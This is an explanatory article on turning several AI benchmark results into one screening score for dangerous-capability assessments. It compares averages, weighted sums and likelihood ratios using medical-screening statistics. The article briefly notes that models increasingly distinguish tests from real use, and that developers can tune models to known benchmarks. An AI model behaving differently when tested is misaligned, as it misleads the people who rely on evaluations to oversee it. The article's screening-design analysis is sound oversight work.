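# Likelihood ratios and averages as ways to combine benchmarks when screening AI models for dangerous capabilities

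## What a screening score for AI models is and how it is judged

A screening score is one number that a developer or regulator computes from an AI model's results on several benchmarks, and uses to decide whether the model needs a full assessment for dangerous capabilities. These include helping a novice make a biological weapon and carrying out a serious cyberattack. The simplest way to compute the score is to average the benchmark results. Medical statisticians, who often combine several tests on one patient, have another method, called the likelihood ratio. It compares how common a given set of results is among sick people with how common it is among healthy people. Whether developers and regulators should use it to screen AI models depends on how well it works with few models and awkward data.

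A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a fixed way of marking the answers, and the result is usually the percentage of tasks the model gets right. HumanEval, for instance, consists of programming problems, and LAB-Bench consists of multiple-choice questions on biology. *A Proposal to Identify High-Impact Capabilities in General-Purpose AI Models* (Hobbhahn, Hovy and Vanschoren, 2025) points out that benchmarks are cheap to run and that developers typically run them anyway.

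*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan et al., 2025) defines a dangerous-capability evaluation as a test of whether a model is approaching or has passed a capability threshold, a level of ability at which access to the model would significantly help someone to cause severe harm. Evaluators rarely test the harm itself. They can't ethically check whether an amateur with an AI model can build a bioweapon, for example, so they use proxy tasks. These include multiple-choice questions, open questions whose answers a person marks, and practical tasks that the model attempts as an agent, using tools over many steps. The most laborious are human uplift trials, which measure how far people can get with a difficult task when they have the model's help.

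The same multiple-choice test can therefore serve both as a benchmark and as part of a dangerous-capability evaluation. A full assessment differs mostly in how much effort it takes. It includes elicitation, which means getting the best possible performance out of a model through further training, better prompts and added tools, and it may include months of work by outside experts.

### Why a cheap test comes first

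*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026) gives an idea of how much work an uplift trial takes. The researchers recruited 153 people with minimal laboratory experience and randomly assigned them to work with either the internet alone or the internet and the leading AI models of the day. The participants attempted five laboratory tasks over eight weeks in 39 four-hour sessions, a total of 156 hours for anyone who attended them all. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) gave novices computer-based tasks instead of laboratory work but still needed 57 participants, ten of whom worked through their questions over two months.

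No developer can do this for every model. In the laboratory trial, the researchers chose which AI models to offer based on the models' results on relevant biology benchmarks, which was already an informal screen.

Some companies, such as Microsoft, screen their models formally. Under its *Frontier Governance Framework* (2026), Microsoft runs its most advanced models through benchmarks of six general abilities: general reasoning, science and mathematics, reasoning over long texts, spatial understanding, autonomy and tool use, and software engineering. It calls the results leading indicators. Only models that show frontier-level ability go on to a "deeper capability assessment", which includes adversarial testing and elicitation. Microsoft does this to save resources, because many of the models it builds and uses are optimised for speed rather than advanced ability. It repeats the screen at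 several points in training and at least every six months afterwards. It chooses benchmarks on which the best models typically score below 70%, presumably because a test that every strong model passes would not show which is more capable.

*The Role of AI Safety Benchmarks in Evaluating Systemic Risks* (Vanschoren, 2025), a study for the European Commission's research centre, recommends much the same for regulators: a basket of low-cost benchmarks for all general-purpose models, then expensive safety tests for those that score above a threshold. But Vanschoren doubts that measuring general ability is enough, because a model with middling general scores may still be good at one dangerous thing. The proposal therefore also calls for safety tests on any model that shows warning signs of manipulation or loss of control, or that a developer intends for a high-risk field. Microsoft partly agrees.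 It considers general benchmarks the most useful indicator at present, but intends to move towards direct tests of dangerous capabilities as those tests mature.

OpenAI's first stage tests more directly for dangerous capabilities. The company's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) divides tests into "scalable evaluations", which are automated proxies with thresholds fixed in advance, and "deep dives", such as expert red-teaming (deliberate attempts to draw out harmful behaviour) and wet-lab studies. If a model stays below the thresholds, the company's safety group may end the review there. If it exceeds them, the group can order a deep dive. OpenAI's later *Frontier Governance Framework* cautions that some automated tests can help rule out a capability, but that scoring above their thresholds does not show that a model has it. A screen likewise sorts models into those that need the full assessment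 and those that can skip it. The assessment then determines whether a model has the capability.

### The model as patient

Medicine uses the same two stages. Many people get a cheap test, and the few it flags get a biopsy or a scan. Here the AI model is the patient, the dangerous capability is the disease, each benchmark is a marker, like the level of a protein in the blood, and the full assessment is the diagnosis. A model is called positive if it has the capability and negative if it does not.

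The analogy with medical screening is strained in several places. Medical researchers can often enrol thousands of patients, but *PACE* (2026), a cheap stand-in for costly benchmarks of AI agents, had 14 frontier models on which to fit a formula with 100 inputs. A biopsy usually settles the diagnosis, but OpenAI could conclude only that it was unable to rule out critical capabilities in its Astra model (*Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities*, 2026). Patient populations change little from one year to the next, whereas Hobbhahn and colleagues warn that the populations of models and benchmarks are volatile. A developer can also tune a model to a known set of questions, which a patient cannot do with a blood test. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) note in the second *International AI Safety Report* that models now more often distinguish a test from real use.

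This affects how much anyone should trust the numbers that statisticians use to judge a screening test, but it doesn't change the arithmetic.

### Thresholds, the ROC curve and the AUC

Suppose that a regulator has fully assessed 50 models and found 10 positive and 40 negative. The regulator also has a screening score for each, from 0 to 100, and wants to know how well the score would have done. To use it, the regulator must choose a threshold and flag every model at or above it. Two numbers describe the result. The true positive rate, which doctors call sensitivity, is the share of positive models that the score flags. The false positive rate is the share of negative models that it flags, and equals one minus what doctors call specificity. In this invented example, four thresholds give the following:

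| Threshold | Positives flagged (of 10) | Negatives flagged (of 40) | True positive rate | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80 | 4 | 2 | 40% | 5% |
| 60 | 8 | 8 | 80% | 20% |
| 40 | 10 | 20 | 100% | 50% |
| 0 | 10 | 40 | 100% | 100% |

Lowering the threshold catches more positive models but also raises more false alarms. The receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve plots this tradeoff, with the false positive rate on the horizontal axis and the true positive rate on the vertical axis. Here it runs from the bottom left corner, where the regulator flags no models, through (5%, 40%), (20%, 80%) and (50%, 100%) to the top right corner, where the regulator flags every model. A score with no information would give a straight diagonal line between these corners, and a perfect score would give a curve that goes straight up the left side and then along the top.

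The area under the ROC curve, or AUC, summarizes the plot as one number, the chance that a randomly chosen positive model scores above a randomly chosen negative one, with ties counting half. The example contains 10 × 40 = 400 such pairs. If models between the same two thresholds count as tied, each of the four positives at 80 or above outscores 38 negatives and ties with two, for 39 points. Each of the four between 60 and 80 outscores 32 and ties with six, for 35 points, and each of the last two outscores 20 and ties with 12, for 26. The total is 156 + 140 + 52 = 348, so the AUC is 348/400 = 0.87. A score with no information has an AUC of 0.5, and a perfect one has an AUC of 1.

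Neither rate depends on how common positive models are, so both are convenient for comparing scores, but the regulator's workload does depend on it. At a threshold of 60, the regulator sends 16 models for full assessment, and 8 of them turn out positive. With 400 negative models instead of 40, and the same two rates, the regulator would send 88 models, of which 8 would be positive. OpenAI wants its evaluations to have "high precision and high recall". Recall is another name for the true positive rate, and precision is the share of flagged models that are positive. In this example, recall is the same in both populations, but precision falls from 50% in the first to about 9% in the second.

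With only 10 positive models, each one changes the true positive rate by ten percentage points, so a ten-point difference between two scores' true positive rates may be due to a single model.

### What each error costs

According to *What Makes an Evaluation Useful?* (Gekker, Segal and colleagues, 2025), an evaluation that fails to identify a dangerous capability may lead to decisions with serious consequences. One that is too strict may needlessly hold back useful models, and people may stop trusting it before a real risk arrives. The two errors differ more in severity for a screen than for a final verdict, because a false alarm from a screen leads to an unnecessary assessment and some delay, not to a ban. A dangerous model that the screen misses may be released to the public without the safeguards it needs.

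The best threshold in the table depends on how much worse a missed positive is than a false alarm. Lowering the threshold from 80 to 60 catches four more positive models and adds six false alarms, which is worthwhile if a miss is more than one and a half times as bad as a false alarm. Lowering it from 60 to 40 catches the last two positive models and adds 12 false alarms, which is worthwhile only if a miss is more than six times as bad.

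There is no agreed figure for this ratio, but developers act as though it were high. OpenAI has treated models as over a threshold when it could not rule that out, even without direct evidence. According to Bengio and colleagues, several companies added safeguards to models they released in 2025 because tests could not exclude meaningful help to novices with biological weapons. But limited capacity is a reason to tolerate fewer false alarms. A regulator with staff for five full assessments a year cannot act on 20 false alarms, however little harm each one does compared with a catastrophe.

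This is why the AUC can mislead. Call the score in the table A, and take a second score, B, for the same 50 models. B's top nine models are seven positives and two negatives, but it ranks the other three positives so low that it has caught only one of them by the time it has flagged 20 negatives. Its AUC is 0.80, against 0.87 for A. Yet a regulator who can tolerate a false positive rate of 5% (two negatives) catches seven positive models with B and only four with A. At 20% (eight negatives), the regulator catches seven with B and eight with A.

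The choice between A and B also depends on how much worse a miss is than a false alarm. If a miss counts as three false alarms, B at its best threshold has three misses and two false alarms, for a weighted total of 11, while A's lowest total is 14. If a miss counts as ten false alarms, A can catch every dangerous model with 20 false alarms, for a total of 20, while B's lowest total is 32. Above a ratio of six, A is the better score. The AUC averages over all false positive rates, including many that no regulator would choose, so the part of the curve near the intended threshold matters more than the total area.

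### Three ways to make one number out of several

The plain average gives every benchmark the same weight. A model with 90 on a biology test and 30 on a programming test gets 60, and so does a model with 60 on both.

A weighted sum lets some benchmarks count for more than others. With a weight of 0.8 on biology and 0.2 on programming, the first model gets 78 and the second still gets 60. Experts can choose the weights, or a statistician can fit them to data, as Hobbhahn and colleagues do in their proposal for the EU. But once the weights are set, one point in biology always counts as much as four in programming in this example, whether the model is weak or strong and whatever its other results are.

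The likelihood ratio does not have that restriction. For any set of results, it is the probability that a positive model has them divided by the probability that a negative model does. If 20% of positive models have results like 90 and 30, and 2% of negative models do, the ratio is 10. The ratio can be high for an unusual combination of middling results, and it can stay the same as one benchmark score rises if both probabilities change by the same factor. It can also be converted into a risk score, which is the probability that the model is positive given its results. In the population of 10 positives and 40 negatives, the odds start at 1 to 4. A ratio of 10 raises them to 10 to 4, which is a probability of about 71%. The conversion keeps the models in the same order, so the risk score and the likelihood ratio flag the same ones.

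When both probabilities are known exactly, no other score can beat the likelihood ratio. In practice, evaluators have to estimate them, and the estimate of one depends entirely on positive models, which are scarce. The plain average needs no estimates, and a weighted sum needs one weight for each benchmark. A poorly estimated likelihood ratio could easily do worse than either.

A regulator can catch every positive model with any score by flagging enough models, so a fair comparison of scores has to hold the false positive rate fixed. The regulator decides what share of negative models it can assess in full, say 5%, and sets each score's threshold to match. The better score is the one that catches more of the positive models at that rate.

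## Why the likelihood ratio is the best possible score when the distributions are known

The problem of catching as many positives as possible at a fixed false positive rate has an exact solution. Neyman and Pearson (1933), in *On the Problem of the most Efficient Tests of Statistical Hypotheses*, worked it out for scientists deciding whether to reject a hypothesis. A scientist can reject a true hypothesis or accept a false one, which Neyman and Pearson compared to a court convicting an innocent man or acquitting a guilty one. In their view, which error is worse depends on the consequences, and mathematics can only show how to control the two. So they fixed how often a rule may reject a true hypothesis and looked for the rule that least often accepts a false one. In screening, the hypothesis is that an AI model is negative, so rejecting a true hypothesis is a false positive and accepting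 a false one is a missed positive.

Neyman and Pearson complained that statisticians often seemed to choose their summaries of the data by "a happy intuition". In one of their examples, a scientist has five measurements from a population with a known mean, and wants to know whether they vary more than they should. The scientist could measure their spread around the known mean or around their own average, and could set either test to raise a false alarm 1% of the time. But if the true standard deviation is twice what it should be, the test that uses the known mean misses this 42% of the time, and the other 49%. Their general result, now called the Neyman-Pearson lemma, is that no summary gives a lower miss rate than the likelihood ratio at the same false alarm rate.

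### An example with two benchmarks

Take two invented benchmarks, A and B, each of which a model either passes or fails. Suppose that a regulator knows exactly how often positive and negative models get each combination of results:

| Result | Share of positives | Share of negatives | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passes neither | 5% | 50% | 0.1 |
| Passes A only | 10% | 35% | 0.29 |
| Passes B only | 35% | 5% | 7 |
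| Passes both | 50% | 10% | 5 |

Passing only B is more suspicious here than passing both. That might happen if some developers trained their models narrowly on a dangerous subject and this weakened the general ability that A measures.

The regulator can treat the false positive rate as a budget when choosing which results to flag. Flagging the models that pass only B uses five percentage points of that budget and catches 35% of the positives. *Neyman-Pearson Hypothesis Testing* (Brown, 2011) compares this to a hiker who has $5 for food and wants as many calories as possible. The options are a candy bar with 200 calories for $2, a bag of nuts with 270 for $3, potato chips with 160 for $2 and crackers with 60 for $1. The hiker should rank the food by calories per dollar and buy from the top of the list, so the hiker buys the candy bar and the nuts. The likelihood ratio corresponds to calories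 per dollar, because it is the share of positives caught per unit of false positive rate.

With a budget of 15%, a regulator using the likelihood ratio flags the models that pass only B, then those that pass both. This uses the whole budget and catches 85% of the positives. A regulator using the plain average first flags the models that pass both, which uses ten points and catches 50% of the positives. The models that pass only A then tie with those that pass only B. Together these make up 40% of the negatives, so the remaining five points cover only one in eight of them, chosen at random. This brings the share of positives caught to about 56%. The average has an AUC of about 0.80, against about 0.87 for the likelihood ratio.

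Much of this gap comes from the equal weights. A weighted sum that counts B for more than A also catches 85% of the positives at a false positive rate of 15%, and has an AUC of about 0.86. It does worse than the likelihood ratio at lower false positive rates because it still ranks models that pass both benchmarks highest. At a false positive rate of 5%, it catches 25% of the positives, while the likelihood ratio catches 35%.

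### The proof

The hiker's method works for any number of benchmarks and any kind of result. Let f be the share of positive models that get a particular result, and g the share of negative models that get it, so the likelihood ratio is f/g. Suppose a regulator flags every result with a ratio above some threshold t, and a rival flags a different set with a false positive rate that is no higher. Results that both flag don't affect the comparison, so only the results that the rival drops or adds matter.

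1. Every result that the rival drops has a ratio above t. The true positive rate that the rival loses is therefore at least t times the false positive rate that the rival saves.
2. Every result that the rival adds has a ratio of t or less. The true positive rate that the rival gains is therefore at most t times the extra false positive rate.
3. The rival's total false positive rate is no higher than the regulator's, so the extra false positive rate is no more than the amount saved.

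Putting these together:

gain in true positives ≤ t × extra false positives ≤ t × false positives saved ≤ loss in true positives

So the rival score cannot outperform the likelihood ratio. This is essentially Neyman and Pearson's argument, and it doesn't depend on the shape of either distribution.

The plain average in the example is one such rival. Compared with the likelihood ratio, it stops flagging seven-eighths of the models that pass only B and starts flagging one-eighth of those that pass only A. These changes move the false positive rate by about 4.4 percentage points in opposite directions, so it stays about the same. But dropping the B models lowers the true positive rate by about 31 points, and adding the A models raises it by only about one.

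*The Shadow Price of Power* (2009), an essay on the lemma, gives an economic explanation of why the regulator should divide f by g rather than subtract g from f. The benefit of flagging a result is f, and its cost is g multiplied by the price of a false positive, which depends on how tight the budget is. A result is worth flagging if its benefit exceeds its cost, or equivalently if f/g exceeds the price. Subtraction fixes the price at one, whatever the budget. In the example, f minus g is 40 points for models that pass both benchmarks and 30 for those that pass only B. A regulator who used the difference would start with the models that pass both, and at a false positive rate of 5% would catch 25% of the positives instead of the 35% caught by using the ratio.

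The likelihood ratio is also the slope of the ROC curve. In the example, each of the first five percentage points of false positive rate adds seven points of true positive rate, and each of the next ten adds five. After that, a point adds only 0.29. Since the regulator always picks the remaining result with the highest ratio, the slope never rises from left to right.

Sometimes no threshold uses up the budget exactly. With a budget of 10%, the regulator in the example can flag the models that pass only B, which leaves five percentage points, but flagging those that pass both would take ten. The full version of the lemma, set out in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Optimal Receiver Operating Characteristic Curves* (2022), flags everything above the threshold and tosses a biased coin for cases exactly on it. Here the regulator would flag half of the models that pass both, and catch 60% of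 the positives. The Stanford lecture notes *Simple alternatives and the Neyman-Pearson lemma* (2016) point out that people may not accept a finding that rests on a coin toss, and suggest a stricter threshold instead. A coin toss is easier to defend in screening, where it decides only which models get a full assessment. Ties are also rarer when benchmarks give percentages rather than passes and fails.

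### From hypothesis tests to screening panels

Researchers in signal detection theory, which deals with telling signals from noise, had long known that the lemma applies to ROC curves. But according to *Combining Predictors for Classification using the Area Under the ROC Curve* (Pepe, Cai and colleagues, 2005), statisticians had only recently highlighted this, in *Combining several screening tests* (McIntosh and Pepe, 2002). McIntosh and Pepe were interested in cancer screening. No single blood marker was accurate enough to screen a whole population, so a successful programme would probably need to combine several.

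They showed that the best way to combine the markers is the risk score, the probability of disease given all the results. As Pepe and colleagues explain, no other rule that uses the same markers can have even one point above the risk score's ROC curve. It therefore also has the largest possible AUC. The ROC curves of the two scores in the previous section crossed, so the choice between them depended on the costs of the two errors. The risk score is the best choice whatever those costs are, though the choice of threshold still depends on them.

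Bayesian statisticians already favoured the risk score because it minimises the expected loss from errors. But their argument requires someone to assign a loss to each error. McIntosh and Pepe's argument does not, which is useful for AI models because nobody has agreed on those losses. More than twenty years after McIntosh and Pepe, Zheng, Li and Yu (2026), in *Maximum smoothed likelihood method for the combination of multiple diagnostic tests*, still describe the likelihood ratio as the "gold standard" for combining markers.

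### The risk score and base rates

The conversion of a likelihood ratio into a risk score in the previous section relied on Bayes' rule, which says how to update a probability on new evidence. The rule is simplest in terms of odds, meaning the probability that a model is positive divided by the probability that it is negative. The prior odds are the odds before anyone has seen the model's results, and depend only on the base rate, the share of all models that are positive. The posterior odds take the results into account:

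posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

Taking logarithms turns the multiplication into addition:

log posterior odds = log prior odds + log likelihood ratio

The prior odds are the same for every model in the population, so they add the same amount to every model's total and don't change the order. Converting the odds to a probability doesn't change the order either. With the earlier prior odds of 1 to 4, for example, a model that passes only B has log posterior odds of −1.39 + 1.95 = 0.56 (in natural logarithms), which is a probability of 64%.

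The risk itself depends heavily on the base rate. The next table gives the probability that a model is positive in the two populations from the previous section:

| Result | Likelihood ratio | Risk with 10 positives and 40 negatives | Risk with 10 positives and 400 negatives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passes B only | 7 | 64% | 15% |
| Passes both | 5 | 56% | 11% |
| Passes A only | 0.29 | 7% | 0.7% |
| Passes neither | 0.1 | 2% | 0.2% |

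The order is the same in both populations, but a fixed cut-off on the risk has different effects. A regulator who flagged every model with a risk above 50% would catch 85% of the positives if there were 40 negatives, but none if there were 400.

If the regulator can say how much worse a miss is than a false alarm, Bayes' rule also gives the right cut-off. The regulator should flag a model when its posterior odds exceed the harm of a false alarm divided by the harm of a miss. If a miss is five times as bad, that means flagging models with odds above 1 to 5, which is a risk of about 17%. The regulator would then flag every model that passes B in the smaller population and no models in the larger one, where positives are so rare that even a likelihood ratio of 7 doesn't justify an assessment.

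Nobody knows what share of future AI models will have a given dangerous capability. A regulator can still rank models without knowing that share, and can set the threshold by the false positive rate. Not needing the share also makes data easier to collect. Pepe and colleagues note that medical researchers often recruit people with a disease and people without it as separate groups, because this takes far fewer people when the disease is rare. A risk score from such a study gives the wrong probabilities for the general population, because the researchers chose its base rate, but it still ranks people in the right order.

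### Rescaling a benchmark

The likelihood ratio also doesn't depend on the scale of each benchmark. Suppose that one benchmark is a multiple-choice test with four options, on which guessing gets 25%. Some evaluators would report the raw percentage, and others would correct for guessing by subtracting 25 and dividing by 0.75, so that guessing gets 0 and a perfect paper still gets 100. Take two models that also attempt a practical test, where no correction is necessary:

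| | Multiple choice, raw | Multiple choice, corrected | Practical test | Average with raw score | Average with corrected score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model X | 70 | 60 | 40 | 55 | 50 |
| Model Y | 55 | 40 | 57 | 56 | 48.5 |

The average puts Y ahead with raw scores and X ahead with corrected ones, although neither model has answered any question differently.

The correction doesn't change the likelihood ratio. The models that scored 70 before the correction are the ones that score 60 after it, so the share of positives and the share of negatives with that score stay the same. For scores on a continuous scale, f and g are densities, meaning shares per unit of score. Stretching the scale divides both by the same factor, which cancels in the ratio. The ratio also stays the same under any other one-to-one transformation, including curved ones such as a logarithm and reversals such as reporting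 errors instead of correct answers.

A transformation that gives different results the same label can lose information. If the regulator in the earlier example recorded only how many benchmarks each model passed, models that passed only A would be grouped with those that passed only B. That group contains 45% of the positives and 40% of the negatives, so its likelihood ratio is about 1.1, between 0.1 for models that pass neither and 5 for models that pass both. The likelihood ratio would then rank models exactly as the average does, so in this example the average is the best possible score for someone who knows only the number of passes. It does worse than the likelihood ratio in the full table because it ignores which benchmark a model passed.

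### What the lemma assumes

The regulator has to know both distributions, meaning how likely each combination of results is among positives and among negatives. These probabilities can't be worked out from the pass rates on each benchmark separately. In the two-benchmark example, 60% of positives and 45% of negatives pass A, so passing A is by itself mild evidence that a model is positive. For B, the pass rates are 85% and 15%. If the regulator treated the benchmarks as independent and multiplied their separate ratios, models that pass both would get about 7.6 and those that pass only B about 4.1. The true ratios are 5 and 7, so this shortcut puts the two groups in the wrong order. The mistake comes mainly from the negatives, 10% of which pass both benchmarks, whereas independence would imply about 7%.

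There must also be one distribution for positives and one for negatives. Neyman and Pearson called a hypothesis simple if it specifies the probabilities completely, and showed that different alternatives can have different best rules. But in one example in Stanford's notes, the same rule is best for detecting an upward shift in a set of measurements, however large the shift is. No single rule is best for both upward and downward shifts, though. Similarly, some AI models may be dangerous because they are good at everything and others because of specialised training. If the regulator knows the proportions of the two kinds, the lemma applies to their combined distribution. Otherwise there may be no single best score. The lemma also counts all positive models equally, even if some could do far more harm than others.

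Another assumption is that the population stays the same. A change in the base rate does not affect how the likelihood ratio ranks models, but a change in how positives or negatives perform can. Suppose developers begin to train on material similar to benchmark B, and 30% of all negative models move from passing neither benchmark to passing only B. The likelihood ratio for passing only B falls from 7 to 1. A regulator who keeps the old rule still catches 85% of the positives, but the false positive rate rises from 15% to 45%.

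The labels must be correct too. If assessors mislabel some models at random in the full assessments, regardless of the models' benchmark results, the likelihood ratio still puts models in the right order, provided the errors are not too common. Systematic errors are more harmful. If assessors try less hard to draw out the abilities of models with weak benchmark results, they will label some dangerous models negative, and a score based on those labels will rank similar models too low.

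The proof no longer applies if the regulator has to estimate the distributions, even if all the other conditions hold. The estimated ratio is the best score for the estimated distributions, but it may be a poor one for the real distributions. In the example, 5% of negatives pass only B. A random sample of 40 negative models has about a 13% chance of including none that do, which would make the estimated ratio for that result infinite. The problem grows quickly with the number of benchmarks, since ten pass/fail benchmarks have 1,024 possible combinations of results, most of which would not occur in a sample of 50 models.

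Statisticians usually deal with this by assuming that the risk follows a simple formula, such as logistic regression, which has only a constant and one weight for each marker. McIntosh and Pepe recommended methods of this kind, "at least in large samples". But the formula may be wrong. In data on prostate cancer, Pepe and colleagues found pairs of proteins for which a fitted logistic score separated patients from healthy men less well than one of the two proteins did alone.

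## When a weighted sum or a plain average does as well, and when it fails

A screening score only has to put models in the same order as the likelihood ratio does. As Pepe and colleagues point out, a weighted sum does this whenever the probability that a model is positive rises with the sum and depends on nothing else in the results. The plain average is just as good if the right weights are also equal. Some simple kinds of benchmark data meet these conditions exactly. For other kinds, a regulator can calculate how much it loses by adding up the scores.

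### Normal scores with the same spread

Suppose that scores on one benchmark follow a normal distribution, the familiar bell curve, in both groups. The standard deviation is 1 in each, and the mean is 0 for negative models and d for positive ones. The logarithm of a normal curve is a parabola. If two curves have the same width, subtracting one parabola from the other cancels the squared terms and leaves a straight line:

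log likelihood ratio = d × score − d²/2

Each extra point therefore multiplies the likelihood ratio by the same factor, whether the model is weak or strong.

The squared terms also cancel with several benchmarks, provided that both groups have the same covariance matrix. This is a table of how much each benchmark varies and how closely each pair varies together. If Σ is the matrix and δ is the list of differences between the positive and negative means, the log ratio is a constant plus a weighted sum of the scores, with weights

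w = Σ⁻¹δ

When benchmarks are uncorrelated, each one's weight is the difference in mean score between models with and without the dangerous capability, divided by the variance of the scores, so noisy benchmarks count for less. When benchmarks are correlated, the weights are calculated with the inverse covariance matrix, which also accounts for the information they share.

The statistician Ronald Fisher proposed these weights in 1936 to tell species of iris apart by the measurements of their flowers. He sought the weighted sum that put the group means furthest apart relative to the spread within each group. *The Statistical Compass* (2026) applies the same method to cells, reducing the activity of many genes to one score for the evidence that a cell is of a given type.

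Su and Liu (1993), in *Linear-Combinations of Multiple Diagnostic Markers*, showed that Fisher's weights give the best weighted sum at every false positive rate, even if one covariance matrix is a multiple of the other. Meisner, Carone and colleagues (2019), in *Combining Biomarkers by Maximizing the True Positive Rate*, explain that this weighted sum also beats every nonlinear score when the matrices are equal, but not when they are merely proportional.

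### Two correlated benchmarks

The table below shows results for two benchmarks, A and B, whose scores are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1 and a correlation of 0.7 in both groups. The results come from the formulas in Bansal and Pepe (2011), *When Does Combining Markers Improve Classification Performance*. The last column is the best weight for B when A has a weight of 1.

| Difference in means on A | Difference in means on B | AUC of A alone | AUC of the average | Best possible AUC | Best weight for B |
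|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.76 | 0.78 | 0.78 | 1 |
| 1.5 | 1.05 | 0.86 | 0.84 | 0.86 | 0 |
| 1.5 | 0.5 | 0.86 | 0.78 | 0.88 | −0.48 |
| 1.5 | 0 | 0.86 | 0.72 | 0.93 | −0.7 |

In the first row, the benchmarks are equally informative and the average is the best possible score. It is only slightly better than A alone, because B mostly repeats the information in A.

In the third row, the average catches only 29% of the positives at a false positive rate of 5%, compared with 44% for A alone and 52% for the best score. The best score is A minus about half of B, even though positive models do better than negative ones on B.

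B has a negative weight because a score on B means something different once the regulator knows the score on A. Among negative models that score 2 on A, the mean score on B is 0.7 × 2 = 1.4. Among positive models with the same score on A, it is 0.5 + 0.7 × (2 − 1.5) = 0.85. So if two models have the same score on A, the one with the lower score on B is more likely to be dangerous. A model that scores 2 on both benchmarks has a likelihood ratio of about 2.5, while one that scores 2 on A and 0 on B has a ratio of about 22, yet the average ranks the first model as more dangerous.

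This could happen if A measured both dangerous knowledge and general ability, while B measured mostly general ability. A high score on A alone would then be more worrying than high scores on both, because general ability couldn't explain it. The negative weight doesn't mean doing well on B makes a model safer.

In the last row, B alone can't distinguish positive from negative models, but using it raises the AUC from 0.86 to 0.93. Bansal and Pepe give a medical parallel. A patient's earlier level of a marker may be uninformative alone, but subtracting it from the current level gives the change, which may be an excellent sign of disease. They also simulated pairs of markers in which the first had an AUC of 0.7, and looked for the best second marker. Choosing second markers that did well alone gave pairs with AUCs of about 0.77. The best available pair had an AUC of 0.95. Its second marker was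 useless alone but had a correlation of 0.95 with the first.

By contrast, a second marker that does well alone may add very little. In *Building Multi-Marker Algorithms for Disease Prediction*, Pinsky and Zhu (2011) wanted to explain why 27 additional markers for ovarian cancer had improved little on the main one, although many were good predictors. They concluded that a marker positively correlated with the main one is unlikely to add much, while a negatively correlated marker always adds something. Benchmarks of related abilities are probably positively correlated, so a regulator may gain less from a long list of them than one would expect from their individual AUCs.

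Negative weights are risky, though. Suppose the regulator uses the weight of −0.48 from the third row, but the true correlation is 0.2. The score's AUC is then 0.81, which is worse than A alone (0.86) and slightly worse than the average (0.82). A negative weight also gives developers a perverse incentive, since they could lower a model's screening score by training it to do better on B.

### Tests of a single ability

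The average can also be optimal for right and wrong answers, which are nothing like a bell curve. The Danish mathematician Georg Rasch proposed a model of tests in which each test-taker has one ability, θ, and each question has a difficulty, b. The probability of a correct answer is

P(correct) = e^(θ − b) / (1 + e^(θ − b))

For a given ability, the answers are independent, so the probability of a whole set of answers is the product of the probabilities of the individual answers. This product splits into one factor that depends on the ability and the number of correct answers, and another that depends on which questions the test-taker got right but not on ability.

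If an easy question has a difficulty of 0 and a hard one has a difficulty of 2, test-takers who get exactly one right are e² ≈ 7.4 times as likely to get the easy one as the hard one, whatever their ability. So once we know the total, knowing which question they got right tells us nothing more about their ability.

If an AI model's danger depends only on this ability, the second factor is the same for positive and negative models and cancels in the likelihood ratio. If danger also becomes more likely as ability rises, the ratio rises with the number of correct answers, so both rank models in the same order, whatever the distribution of ability in each group.

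Averaging several benchmark percentages can weight questions differently from counting all the correct answers. If one benchmark has 200 questions and another has 50, averaging gives each question on the shorter one four times as much weight. Under Rasch's model, the regulator should pool the questions and use the total instead.

Rasch's model also assumes that every question separates strong from weak test-takers equally sharply. A common extension gives each question its own discrimination, a number a that multiplies θ − b. The best score is then a weighted sum in which each correct answer counts for its question's value of a. No fixed set of weights is exactly right if models can guess, as on a multiple-choice test. A weak model that gets a very hard question right was probably lucky, so the value of a correct answer depends on the model's ability.

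The single-ability assumption also rules out negative weights in the normal case. Suppose each benchmark score is a multiple of one ability plus independent noise, and the two groups differ only in mean ability. Fisher's weight for each benchmark is then proportional to that multiple divided by the noise variance, so it is positive whenever ability raises the score. No single ability could produce the third row of the table. A's difference in means is three times B's, so A's score would have to depend on ability three times as strongly. With a correlation of 0.7, the variance in A due to ability alone would then be 2.1, which exceeds A's total variance of 1. One-factor indices of AI capability rest on a similar assumption, so they suit screening only if danger rises with general ability.

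### Groups that differ in spread or correlation

If scores are normal but one group is more spread out, the two parabolas have different widths and the squared terms no longer cancel. Xu, Fang and colleagues (2015), in *Flexible combination of multiple diagnostic biomarkers to improve diagnostic accuracy*, give an example with two uncorrelated markers. Both have a mean of 1 among the sick and 0 among the healthy. If all the variances are 1, the best score is the sum of the markers. If the variances among the healthy are 2, the log ratio is

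log likelihood ratio = 1.69 − ¼[(A − 2)² + (B − 2)²]

The most suspicious result is now 2 on both markers, and the ratio falls in every direction from there. A result of 5 on both gives a ratio of only 0.06, because such extreme values are more common in the more variable group.

A regulator would rightly be reluctant to clear a model for doing too well, because the formula depends on the normal curve being accurate far from the mean, where there are few data. Ignoring the squared terms lowers the AUC only slightly here, from a best possible 0.81 to 0.79 for the plain average.

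A difference in correlation can do more damage. Suppose that both benchmarks have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1 in each group, but have a correlation of 0.7 among positives and none among negatives. Any weighted sum of these scores has a distribution that is symmetric around zero in both groups. A random positive model is therefore equally likely to be above or below a random negative one, and every weighted sum has an AUC of 0.5. But the log likelihood ratio is

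log likelihood ratio = 0.34 + 1.37AB − 0.48(A² + B²)

and has an AUC of about 0.71. The product AB is large when the results agree. A model with 1.5 on both benchmarks has a ratio of 3.5, and one with 1.5 on A and −1.5 on B has a ratio of 0.007. A model with −1.5 on both also has a ratio of 3.5.

The example is artificial, because dangerous models would normally do better on at least one benchmark. It also exaggerates how badly the plain average fails. The average still catches about 10% of the positives at a false positive rate of 5%, because it varies more among positives than among negatives.

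Bansal and Pepe studied a more realistic case, with two markers that each have an AUC of 0.7. At a false positive rate of 5%, each marker alone catches 18% of the sick. The best combination catches 28% if the markers are uncorrelated among both the sick and the healthy, and 40% if they have a correlation of 0.8 among the sick only. This correlation could occur if both markers rise as a disease becomes more severe. Dangerous AI models might show a similar pattern if they range from barely over the threshold to far beyond it. A weighted sum did about as well as the best combination when the correlation among the sick was below 0.5 and the second marker had an AUC of at least 0.6. It did much worse at higher correlations.

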